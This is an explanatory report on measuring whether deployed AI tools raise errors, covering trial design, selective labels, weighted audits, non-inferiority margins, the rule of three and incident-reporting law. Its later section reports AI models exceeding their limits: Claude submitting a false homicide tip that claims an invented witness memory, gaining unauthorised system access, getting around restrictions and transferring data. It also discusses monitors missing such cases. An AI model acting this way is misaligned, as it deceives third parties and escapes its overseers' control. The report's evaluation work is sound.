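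| Outcome | Rate without the tool | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment error, judged from the note | 57% | 2,100 |
| Not feeling better after eight days | 4.3% | 58,000 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.0% | 128,000 |
| Hospitalisation or death within 14 days | 0.37% | 700,000 |

Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the second Penda trial, gave NPR a similar figure, saying that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The researchers considered extending their trial but decided against it because of cost and logistics.

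Studies that measure outcomes on a continuous scale can need far fewer patients. Suppose a tool lowers blood pressure by an average of 3 mmHg in patients with hypertension, and the standard deviation between patients is 15 mmHg. With the same allowance for clustering, about 1,200 patients would be enough to detect the effect. Research staff should take the readings some months later, so that the result doesn't depend on what the clinician wrote.

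Researchers can also observe visits directly or send standardised patients, people trained to present the same case to many clinicians who do not know they are being tested. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) describes how to design such studies. The standardised patient reports what the clinician asked and did, and the researchers know the right diagnosis in advance. This avoids the problem of rare outcomes because every visit tests the clinician. However, the method measures what clinicians do, not whether patients recover, and it works only for conditions that a healthy person can convincingly present. *Quality of care*, a review of these methods, warns that missing and inconsistent records undermine studies that rely on them in places with few resources.

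### Checks for the invented office

A benefits office can check its files by interviewing claimants again and collecting new evidence, as SNAP's auditors do. Detecting a fall in wrong payments from 5.2% to 4.4% this way would take about 11,200 interviews in each group, and more after allowing for clustering. Finding out whether better paperwork explains the recorded improvement could take far fewer interviews.

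In month 24, reviewers marked 180 of 3,000 checked cases from the assisted teams as wrong, and 216 of 3,000 from the other teams. The office could reinvestigate those 396 cases. Suppose it found that the payment was correct in 24 of the assisted teams' cases and 48 of the other teams', or 0.8% and 1.6% of all the cases checked. That difference is larger than chance would usually produce if the cases are independent, and as large as the assistant's whole estimated effect. The office should also reinvestigate the cases marked wrong in month 12, if the evidence is still available, in case the groups already differed. It should do the same for a random sample of the cases that reviewers passed, because a payment can be wrong even when the file looks correct.

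The office could also use successful appeals as the outcome, since it already has that data for every case. If claimants win appeals against 1% of decisions and the assistant reduces that rate by 12%, to 0.88%, the office would need about 101,000 decisions in each group to detect the difference. Six teams make that many in less than four months.

However, claimants who receive too much money rarely appeal, and a confident, well-written letter may discourage others from appealing even when they have good grounds. Patients' behavior at Penda was a similarly poor guide to the quality of care. Of the patients given an inappropriate medication, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think the difference reflects whether patients felt they had got the medicine they needed. A tool that stopped unnecessary prescriptions could therefore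 appear to make care worse if an evaluator counted only visits to other clinics.

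## When the model gets only some of the cases

Even an accurate count of errors can mislead if the model and the caseworkers handle different kinds of case. Selective automation means sending to the model, or letting it finish, only some kinds of case. Selection can happen at four points:

- Routing is the choice of which cases the model receives. An office may send it short, routine claims and keep the complicated ones for people.
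- Uptake is the choice by individual workers to use the model or ignore it.
- Acceptance is the choice of which outputs to keep. Caseworkers may send one draft unchanged and rewrite the next.
- Checking is the choice of which finished cases reviewers examine. They may rarely look at those the model completed alone.

### How a better-looking model can add errors

Suppose the invented benefits office lets a model decide its easy cases without a caseworker, and reviewers catch every error. The table shows 10,000 decisions before and after the change.

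| | Cases | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8,000 | 320 (4%), people | 400 (5%), model |
| Hard | 2,000 | 480 (24%), people | 480 (24%), people |
| All | 10,000 | 800 (8.0%) | 880 (8.8%) |

The model makes more mistakes than the people it replaced, and 80 more claimants get a wrong decision. But a dashboard that splits the new figures by who made the decision shows the model getting 5% wrong and people getting 24% wrong, so a manager might well give the model more work. The caseworkers' error rate has tripled from 8% to 24% only because they have lost their easy cases, and none of them has become less accurate.

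Comparing cases of similar difficulty would show that the model's 5% error rate on easy cases is higher than the caseworkers' earlier 4%. But this works only if the office graded difficulty before it routed the cases, and if the grades reflect what makes a case hard. Grades based on the file could miss a claimant's confusion about their own income, for example, which a caseworker may notice on the phone.

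Looking only at easy cases can also miss a benefit. With 8,000 fewer decisions to make, caseworkers could spend longer on the hard ones. If that cut their error rate on hard cases from 24% to 20%, it would prevent 80 errors and offset the model's extra mistakes. Any larger improvement would reduce total errors, even if the model is worse than people on the cases it handles.

### Choices by the people who use it

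Workers can cause the same distortion without a routing rule by choosing whether to use the model. If the office's most careful caseworkers are the first to try an assistant, the assisted cases will contain fewer errors even if the assistant has no effect. A similar problem arose with the projects that adopted Cursor, because they chose to do so.

A strong model can also look weak if people give it harder cases. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Over seven days, the share that developers merged (accepted into the project) was 2.6 percentage points higher for pull requests made with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 than for those made with Claude Fable 5, which scores higher on coding tests. Among pull requests from the same developer and project, the gap shrank to 0.9 points, which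 could be due to chance. Developers might give their hardest tasks to the stronger model, but Hua found no sign of this in the length of descriptions or the share of new features when developers upgraded.

Accepted outputs are a selected group too. Suppose an assistant drafts 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. Caseworkers reject 60 of the wrong drafts and 240 of the right ones, and write those 300 decisions themselves. The 700 drafts they accept contain 40 errors, or 5.7%. That figure understates the model's own error rate, which is 10%, and excludes any mistakes in the rewritten decisions. If caseworkers get 30 of those wrong, the workflow error rate is 7%.

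Acceptance also doesn't show that the work is right, because a merge mainly shows that the developer considered it finished. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, Hua found that developers had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account.

### From access to actual use

The intention-to-treat comparison described earlier solves this problem. It groups teams by whether they have access to the model rather than whether they use it, and calculates the error rate over all eligible cases, whether a person or the model decided them. In the example, teams with access would have an error rate of 8.8% and otherwise identical teams without it would have 8.0%, so access would raise the error rate by 0.8 percentage points.

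To estimate the effect in the cases where staff used the model, the analyst can again divide the effect of access by the share of cases with use. But people without official access often use AI anyway, so the divisor should be the difference in use between the two groups:

effect among users = effect of access ÷ (share of cases using the model with access − share using it without access)

In this example, the estimate is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 − 0) = +1.0 point, which matches the true rise from 4% to 5% on the easy cases. If access instead lowers errors by 0.8 points, and staff use a model on 70% of cases with access and 20% without, the effect among users is −0.8 ÷ (0.7 − 0.2) = −1.6 points. An analyst who overlooked the unofficial use by staff without access would divide by 0.7 and get −1.1 points.

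The division requires five things to be true:

- Access is random, or as good as random.
- Access affects errors only through use. If caseworkers used the time saved to cut errors on hard cases to 22%, the formula would give +0.5 points, although the model would still add a full point on the cases it decides.
- There is no spillover between teams.
- Access never leads anyone to use a model less. A caseworker might abandon a private chatbot once the office provides an official tool that logs every query.
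- Access changes use by a reasonable amount. Dividing by a small number magnifies chance errors along with the effect.

Even then, the answer applies only to cases where access changed whether staff used the model. In the example, it doesn't show how the model would handle hard cases.

In June 2026 a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Hua used the interruption to estimate the effect of having access, following 297 developers who had been using Fable 5 and comparing them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero (−1.4 to +4.3).

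Developers named Fable 5 in 82% of their pull requests just before the suspension. That share fell to 1% during the suspension and recovered to only 27% afterwards, so access changed use by about 54 points on average. Dividing 1.4 by 0.54 gives 2.6, close to Hua's estimate of 2.7 points for pull requests that used Fable 5. The interval for that estimate is wider, from −2.6 to +8.0.

Hua counted reverts, in which a developer withdraws a merged change, as well as merges, which do not measure errors. The estimated effect of access on reverts was 0.0 points, with an interval of −0.4 to +0.4. That figure would not include mistakes that developers fixed without a formal revert.

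### Errors that nobody looks for

So far, reviewers in the example have caught every error. Suppose instead that they check all 2,000 of the caseworkers' decisions, but only the 400 automated decisions that the model flags as uncertain. They find 480 errors in the caseworkers' decisions and 80 in the flagged ones. They miss the other 320 automated errors, which are among the 7,600 automated decisions they don't check.

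If the office counts unchecked cases as correct, it reports 560 errors in 10,000 decisions, or 5.6%. The error rate then seems to have fallen from 8.0%, when it actually rose to 8.8%. If the office divides by the number of checked cases instead, it reports 560 errors in 2,400 decisions, or 23.3%, which is far above the actual rate.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this kind of difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A label is the recorded right answer for a case, and labels are selective when earlier decisions determine which cases have one. The paper's main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes come from people whom judges thought safe to release.

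*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between a label that exists for everyone but is hidden from the decision-maker and one that exists only if the decision-maker accepts the person. For example, a loan that a bank never made can't be repaid or defaulted on. The benefits office has the first, easier version of the problem, because an unchecked claim still has a correct payment, which a reviewer can usually work out by reopening the file.

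### Random checks in every route

The office can correct its error count by checking a random share of cases in every route, at a rate it sets and records for each. It can then estimate each route's total errors by dividing the errors found there by the checking rate.

| Route | Cases | Checking rate | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 2,000 | 25% | 120 | 120 ÷ 0.25 = 480 |
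| Model, flagged | 400 | 100% | 80 | 80 ÷ 1 = 80 |
| Model, not flagged | 7,600 | 5% | 16 | 16 ÷ 0.05 = 320 |

The weighted estimate is 880 errors, or 8.8%, based on 1,280 checks instead of 2,400. Without the weights, the rate would be 216 ÷ 1,280 = 16.9%, which is too high because reviewers concentrated on the cases most likely to be wrong.

The 95% margin of error for this estimate is about plus or minus 1.6 points if cases are independent. Most of it comes from the unflagged route, where each error found represents 20 errors. Doubling the checks there to 760 would reduce the margin to about 1.2 points. If no cases on a route are checked, weighting cannot make up for the missing data.

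Flags are still useful for finding mistakes to correct. In this example, 20% of flagged cases are wrong, compared with 4% of the other automated cases. But a sample of flagged or difficult cases can rank systems in the wrong order as well as misstate their error rates. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) tested an automatic scorer that flags unsupported assertions in language models' responses. It measured precision as the share of the scorer's flags that a second language model agreed with.

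The scorer's precision in the "Neutral" condition was 67% in an audit weighted towards hard cases and 96% in a representative audit. In the "Spontaneous" condition, it was 68% and 79%. The scorer looked about equally precise in both conditions in the hard-case audit, but clearly less precise in the "Spontaneous" condition in the representative audit. The representative audit had only 48 responses per condition, and neither the auditor nor the scorer was a person, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the shift.

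An automated judge can reduce the number of random checks needed. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having a language model rate every item and people rate a subsample. In the simplest version, the estimate is the model's average rating plus the average difference (human minus model) in a random subsample. Kim recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of item on which the model predicts them poorly. The office would again need to know the chance of selection for each kind.

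### When the right answer never appears

Random checks don't help with refused loans, because no reviewer can look up whether the applicant would have repaid. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes facing this problem while advising a microlending company. Repayment records showed whether the model was right to reject applicants the loan officers had approved, but not whether it was right to approve applicants the officers had rejected.

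Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which uses differences in how lenient judges are. The analyst starts with the defendants whom a lenient judge released and uses the model to remove the riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The analyst then compares failures among the remaining defendants with failures among those the stricter judge released. The comparison is fair only if the two judges received similar defendants.

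Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that randomising the advice lets a trial measure the difference between two error rates even when it cannot measure either one. Suppose a lender randomly divides 2,000 applicants into two groups of 1,000, and officers see the model's advice for only one group. G is the unknown number of applicants in each group who would repay a loan if they got one.

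| | Without advice | With advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 650 | +50 |
| Approved and defaulted | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 580 | +40 |
| Refused but would have repaid | G − 540 | G − 580 | −40 |

Because the division was random, G differs between the two groups only by chance, so it cancels out in the subtraction. Officers with advice made 10 more wrong approvals and 40 fewer wrong refusals, so their error rate was 3 percentage points lower.

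This assumes that the advice affects repayment only through the officer's decision, that the decision on one applicant doesn't affect another, and that both kinds of error are equally bad. If a default is five times as bad as a wrong refusal, the advice made matters worse, since 5 × 10 − 40 = +10. D'Amour points out that the two errors often harm different people, with defaults harming the lender and wrong refusals harming the applicants.

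Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk assessment for a randomly selected subset of bail hearings. The assessment came from a fixed formula, not a language model. Its recommendations did not significantly change how often the judge's decisions were wrong. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendations in 30% of the cases where the judge did not see them and 25% of the cases where the judge did.

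A trial of advice cannot fully determine how a model would perform alone. If the lender's model would approve 50 of every 1,000 applicants whom officers refused, all 50 might repay or all might default. The model's error rate minus the officers' would be 10 percentage points higher if all 50 defaulted than if all 50 repaid. Using results from both groups in the trial narrows this range, as D'Amour explains, but does not eliminate it.

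### METR's missing tasks

All these comparisons need some cases that people handle without the model, and such cases are becoming harder to get. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in its second experiment on software developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source developers, 10 of whom had taken part in METR's first study. Developers listed tasks they planned to do, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each one. The researchers measured how long the tasks took, not how many errors the developers made.

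| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR does not trust the newer estimates. More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. In a survey, 30% to 50% of the participants said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason, though the share of tasks withheld is unknown. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

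METR believes that the true speed-up was larger than the estimates, because the missing developers and tasks were probably those with the most to gain, but how much larger is guesswork. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a speed-up of 6% in the combined data, and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. TFD got 20% by assuming that half of the sample was missing and resembled the most favorable observations. That assumption deliberately favors a large effect, and nobody can tell from the data whether the withheld tasks resembled any of the submitted ones.

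Withheld tasks limit whom the result applies to, but the comparison among submitted tasks is still fair because those tasks were randomly assigned. Unfinished tasks are a bigger problem because they can bias that comparison. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if it was assigned to the no-AI condition, and one completed none of their no-AI tasks.

Suppose the same thing happened in a study of errors. Half the tasks are easy, with a 4% error rate, half are hard, with a 12% error rate, and AI changes neither rate. If people working without AI abandon half their hard tasks and people with AI finish everything, the error rates among finished tasks are 6.7% and 8%, so AI appears to add 1.3 percentage points. An evaluator should therefore report how many tasks each group left unfinished and find out what happened to them.

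The direction of the bias from withheld tasks is also harder to guess for errors than for time. People withhold the tasks where AI saves them the most effort, which could be the ones it does best or the ones they check least.

### Comparisons that are still possible

People who agree to work without AI may use it anyway. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unsanctioned use in the control group among the main threats to such trials, along with unequal compliance and models that change partway through. Paskov, Wei and colleagues heard similar concerns from 16 researchers with experience of these studies (*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026). An office that withholds its assistant from the control group is probably comparing it with a mixture of unaided work and work done with private chatbots, so it should measure AI use in both groups.

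One alternative is to randomise between versions of the model, so that nobody has to give up AI. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to speed up a model-training program. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. Everyone had the same task, so participants could not withhold tasks they disliked. This pilot also measured speed, but the invented office could compare error rates in the same way. It would need to freeze both versions for the duration of the trial, one of the remedies Paskov and colleagues collected.

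Comparing two versions of a model can show an office whether an upgrade changes the error rate, but not whether either version is better than no model. If both versions add one error per 100 cases compared with using no model, the difference between them is zero. The same design can test individual features. For each case, the office could randomly choose whether the caseworker sees the assistant's draft before or after recording their own decision, or whether the assistant points out missing evidence.

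Where the model finishes cases alone, the office can keep a human comparison by sending a random 5% of the easy cases to caseworkers. If 48,000 of its 60,000 monthly decisions are easy, that is 2,400 cases a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 4% and 5%, reviewers would have to check about 6,700 cases from each route, which would take just under three months to collect. The office has to choose these cases at random before anyone looks at the files, and caseworkers must not be able to hand them back to the model.

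## What counts as credible safety evidence after deployment

Vendors and managers often call a deployment safe without specifying whether they mean that average errors did not rise, that rare but severe harm did not rise, or only that nobody has reported harm. There can be good evidence for one of these claims and almost none for another.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Average errors did not rise | A comparison with work done without the model, precise enough to rule out an increase that matters |
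| Rare severe harm did not rise | The same comparison for severe harm alone, usually with far more cases |
| Nobody reported harm | The number of cases in which harm could have occurred, and the share of harms that someone would have recognised and reported |

The overall error rate can fall while severe errors become more common. Suppose the invented benefits office makes 800 errors in 10,000 decisions before deploying the assistant, and 10 of them wrongly stop a claimant's only income. Afterwards it makes 600 errors in the same number of decisions, but 20 of them stop someone's only income. The error rate has fallen by a quarter, while the most severe errors have doubled. To have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling, reviewers would have to check about 23,500 cases in each group, which is nearly eight months of the office's normal sample.

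### Non-inferiority and its margin

When researchers report "no significant difference", they mean that their interval includes zero. A study with very little data will usually get that result even if the tool does harm, because its interval is so wide. Someone who wants to call a tool safe has to rule out harm, and the usual way to do this is a non-inferiority test. Before seeing the results, the analyst chooses a margin, which is the largest increase in errors that the organisation would accept. The tool passes if

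upper end of the interval for (rate with the model − rate without it) < margin

The invented office decides 60,000 cases a month, so a margin of 0.5 percentage points would mean accepting up to 300 more wrong decisions a month once every team has the assistant. The difference-in-differences estimate was −0.8 points. With single months of data, its interval ran from −2.7 to +1.1, so the office could claim neither an improvement nor safety. If the estimate were a 12-month average, the interval would be −1.3 to −0.3, or about −1.6 to 0.0 after allowing for clustering. Both upper limits are well below the margin.

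The second Penda trial in Kenya found no significant difference in treatment failure. Its interval for the odds ratio, 0.55 to 1.08, is compatible with odds of failure up to 8% higher with the tool. The researchers had not set a margin for an acceptable increase beforehand. The tool would have met a margin of 10% higher odds but not one of 5%. Agweyu and colleagues describe the assistance as "safe" in their abstract, but in their discussion they more accurately warn against reading the lack of a difference as evidence of "safety equivalence".

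The trial is more reassuring about average outcomes than "not significant" suggests, because the interval excludes anything worse than about one extra failure per 1,000 patients. But meeting a margin for acceptable harm chosen now would be weak evidence of safety, since anyone can set a margin just above the end of a published interval.

Strict margins are expensive. If the tool truly makes no difference, an 80% chance of passing requires roughly

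cases per group ≈ 7.84 × 2p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

where p is the error rate. At an error rate of 8%, a margin of one point takes about 11,500 checked cases per group and a margin of half a point takes about 46,000. The choice of margin is also partly a moral one. An office might accept slightly more errors in return for clearing a backlog, but the claimants who receive the wrong decisions might not.

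Carelessness in a non-inferiority trial can make a tool look safer than it is, because anything that makes the groups more alike helps the tool pass, whereas it would make a benefit harder to show. In Kenya, a configuration error gave some clinicians in the unassisted group access to the tool, affecting 45 visits, and colleagues in the same clinic could also share what they had learned. Differences between the groups also shrink when clinicians ignore the tool, since bad advice does no harm if nobody follows it.

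Researchers often add a per-protocol analysis, which keeps only the participants who followed the trial's plan. In the Kenya trial, this analysis gave the same odds ratio and interval as the main analysis. But it removed only 33 patients, all from the unassisted group, so it could not show what would happen if clinicians followed the model's advice more often.

Small increases in error can also add up across upgrades. Suppose the invented office tests each new version of its assistant against the previous one with a margin of 0.5 points, and each version is really 0.4 points worse. Every version could pass, yet after five upgrades the error rate would be two points higher. To prevent this, the office has to keep comparing new versions with a fixed standard, ideally work done without the model.

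### Zero harms and the rule of three

Independent reviewers in the Kenyan trial found no causal link between the tool and any of the serious adverse events, which were 27 hospitalisations and six deaths across both groups. How reassuring that zero is depends on the number of patients. If the tool harms a proportion p of them, the chance of seeing no harm among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three:

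highest plausible rate after zero events ≈ 3 ÷ n

For the 4,693 patients in the assisted group, the limit is 0.064%, or about 1 in 1,560. At that rate, Penda's 400,000 visits a year could include up to about 256 seriously harmed patients. If reviewers had found one case, the 3 in the formula would have been about 4.7.

The rule assumes that reviewers would have recognised every harm the tool caused. If they recognise only some, the limit becomes

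3 ÷ (n × catch rate)

With a catch rate of 50%, the limit is about 1 in 780. Harm from bad advice is hard to recognize in medicine because a sick patient's illness is an obvious explanation for getting worse. The trial's expert panel rated 42 of 1,000 pieces of red-alert advice as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, so some of the advice could have caused harm, although clinicians were free to disregard it.

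Counting all serious events in each group avoids having to judge what caused each one. In Kenya, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it were hospitalised or died, giving an odds ratio of 0.77 with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94. The trial therefore can't exclude a near doubling of the odds, or roughly 3.4 more hospitalisations or deaths per 1,000 patients. This is about five times the limit from the rule of three. The wider limit is better to report if there is any real doubt that reviewers could trace harm to the tool.

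Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare severe events. Ruling out one extra hospitalisation or death per 1,000 patients would require about 116,000 patients in total under the non-inferiority formula, before allowing for clustering.

An office can use the rule of three to plan how many decisions to check. Suppose the invented office worries that a draft will cite a law that doesn't exist. To show that this happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions, reviewers would have to check 30,000 decisions from the assisted teams and find no cases, which would take ten months at the current checking rate. The other 270,000 decisions those teams made in that time wouldn't count as evidence, because nobody would have checked them.

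### What incident reports leave out

"No reported harm" is often the only safety evidence available after a launch. In their model of a deployed AI agent, Zhang and Esposito write the number of complaints as

complaints = share of failures that users report × number of sessions × failure rate + noise

We can't calculate the failure rate from a count of complaints or incidents unless we also know the number of uses and the share of failures that people report. Suppose a tool is used a million times in its first year, causes harm in 1 use in 10,000, and users report 10% of the harms. That makes 10 reports. The next year it is used three million times, causes harm in 1 use in 20,000, and users report 20% of the harms. That makes 30 reports, three times as many, even though the rate of harm has halved.

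A false tip to the Philadelphia police shows how long an incident can go unnoticed. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, filled in a police website's form for tips about unsolved murders. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. There was no witness, and the site had not given a description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Because this was a test, it isn't evidence about how often customers' deployments go wrong.

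Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the timeline of a false tip that Claude sent to the police. The notification email went to the police department's spam folder, and no detective saw the tip. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Until late September, a count of known false tips from Claude to the police would have been zero. The police could not have corrected that count because they didn't know the tip existed.

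Anthropic had been reviewing old transcripts (records of what a model did) since July, starting with its cybersecurity tests and leaving scenarios it considered lower-risk until last. That order is sensible, but it means an incident where nobody expects one will take longest to find.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts unintended actions into four categories and describes the impact of the cases "identified to date" as minimal. This assessment covers only the cases Anthropic found. Estimating a rate would also require the number of test runs in which a model could have submitted a harmful form, and the share of such submissions that the review would find. The count also depends on how an incident is defined. Novaknown relays press reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department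 form, which could count as 20 incidents or as one.

Anthropic turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports. One way to test the monitoring would be to plant known violations among ordinary transcripts and count how many it finds.

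Some more serious cases give some idea of how hard it is to establish the catch rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests. The search found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident among them.

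Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The smaller search found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or 1 in 47,000, while the larger one found four in 481 million, or about 1 in 120 million. In many of the added transcripts, the model probably had no chance to break into anything, so including them lowers the rate without making the model any safer.

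Finding all four known incidents again is also weaker evidence than it seems. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The four also weren't a random sample of all incidents, since Anthropic already knew about them when it ran the wider search. Incidents that left less obvious traces might be harder to find.

Public incident databases depend on what companies disclose, and their dates can mislead. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, is dated 1 September but covers events that affected three organisations between April and July. A chart of entries by month would show these events in September.

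Incident reports are still useful, because one well-documented case proves that a failure can happen and often shows how. The transcript records Claude sending the false tip, so no control group is needed to establish that it did. Anthropic's instructions had prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but had not prohibited submitting forms. Other organisations can now close the same gap in their own instructions.

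### Failure rates from live use

Companies that run AI systems can calculate rates more easily than outsiders because they log usage. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings on its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists several rates from the company's automated monitoring. The model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions (individual outputs) and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. The monitoring detected no overtly malicious actions.

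These figures have a denominator, which makes them more useful than a list of incidents. But they are rates per completion, and a manager who assigns whole tasks needs the rate per task. If an agent needs 200 completions to finish a task and violations occur independently, a rate of 0.01% per completion means that about 2% of tasks contain at least one violation. If violations cluster in a few difficult tasks, the share of tasks is lower.

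The rates also count only what the monitor flagged. If it missed half the violations, the real rates would be twice as high, and people would have to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts to estimate how many it missed. The source of the traffic matters just as much, since customers, employees and testers ask a model to do different things. Even a perfectly measured rate for one model can't show whether that model causes more harm than an older model or a person doing the same work.

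The same summary shows how much the choice of cases matters. In coding tests where the evaluators wrote the beginning of the model's output, Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6. Those rates are more than a thousand times higher than the ones from monitoring. Both sets of rates can be accurate, because they describe different behaviours and the tests deliberately put the model in situations where it was likely to fail.

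Zhang and Esposito's figures for the AI job interviewer have a clearer basis, although they come from a recruitment firm rather than an AI laboratory. The share of interviews in which reviewers flagged a critical failure peaked at 6.3% and later fell to 2.5%. The firm conducted between 32,000 and 91,000 interviews a week. At 60,000 interviews a week, a rate of 2.5% would mean about 1,500 with a critical failure each week.

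In 73% of the critical failures, the sound and picture were out of sync, which is a bad experience for a job applicant but less alarming than losing the application. The raw rate in individual batches ranged from zero to 11.1%, with standard errors of one to two points, so a firm could give very different impressions depending on which batch it published. The study can help the firm decide what to fix, but because it had no comparison with human interviewers, it can't show whether using the agent led to more failed interviews than using people would have.

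### What the law requires

Regulators mostly require organisations to collect data and report serious events. None of the main duties described here requires a comparison with work done without AI.

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, to check that they still comply with the Act. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, so the Act could cover a European version of the invented office, although it exempts some tools that only do preparatory work. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits, so providers need to confirm which date applies to them.

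Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents once they have established a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and generally within 15 days of learning about the incident. This works for a dramatic failure with an obvious cause, but badly for a small increase in a common error. If an assistant raised the invented office's error rate from 8% to 9%, there would be 600 more wrong decisions a month, but the office might be unable to show that the assistant caused any particular one.

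In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, normally within 30 days. The FDA cautions that these reports alone aren't enough to establish how often an event occurs or to compare the safety of different devices. In September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, including how to detect a decline, but this request created no new duty for manufacturers.

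State laws on advanced AI concentrate on much larger dangers, such as injuries caused by a loss of control over a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. A wrong benefits decision falls far outside these laws, and the Philadelphia tip probably does too.

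An organisation can therefore follow all of these rules and still not know whether its model increased errors. The monitoring duties still help evaluators because they give organisations a reason to keep logs. If the logs also record whether the model was available for each case and which version handled it, most of the data for a proper comparison will already exist.

### How strong the evidence should be

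Evaluators can reasonably disagree about whether a safety claim needs a randomised trial. The best argument for requiring one is that the increases an organisation wants to rule out are often smaller than the biases in other designs. The invented office wants to rule out a rise of 0.5 points, but the pre-launch trend alone accounted for 1.2 points. Random assignment guards against such biases even when nobody has identified them.

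Trials have limits that more careful randomisation can't fix. The Kenyan trial could not exclude a near doubling of hospitalisations and deaths. Random assignment also doesn't stop reviewers from missing errors in fluent text. And if regulators accepted only trials, organisations that couldn't afford one might deploy anyway without measuring anything.

A well-designed rollout without a lottery can provide credible safety evidence when the margin is larger than any plausible bias. The invented office's 12-month interval, which allows for clustering, is −1.6 to 0.0 points. If the gap between the two groups of teams could have moved by 0.3 points in either direction for reasons unrelated to the assistant, the interval widens to about −1.9 to +0.3. The office can then no longer claim that the assistant reduced errors, but it can still claim that recorded errors did not rise by more than half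 a point.

The weak point is the figure of 0.3, which someone has to choose and justify. The true figure could be much larger if managers gave the assistant to teams that were about to improve anyway. Assigning the assistant at random would mostly remove this doubt. The conclusion also depends on reviewers catching the same share of errors in both groups.

Supporters of continuous monitoring complain instead that results arrive too late. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and its results appeared in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues call their findings a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what the technology can do. Evidence about the job-interviewing agent may have gone out of date in about five weeks.

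Zhang and Esposito derive a rule for how often to review. When each batch of reviews is large enough to make sampling error unimportant, the best interval between batches is

interval = √(2c ÷ (κ × q))

Here c is the cost of a batch, q is the variance that drift adds each week, and κ measures the loss from being wrong about the agent's current reliability. If q quadruples, the firm should review twice as often. If batches become four times as expensive, it should review half as often. Zhang and Esposito also show that reviews don't improve reliability if the firm can't act on the results, for instance because no engineers are free to make repairs. An organisation that pays for a monitoring dashboard should therefore also decide who can switch the model off.

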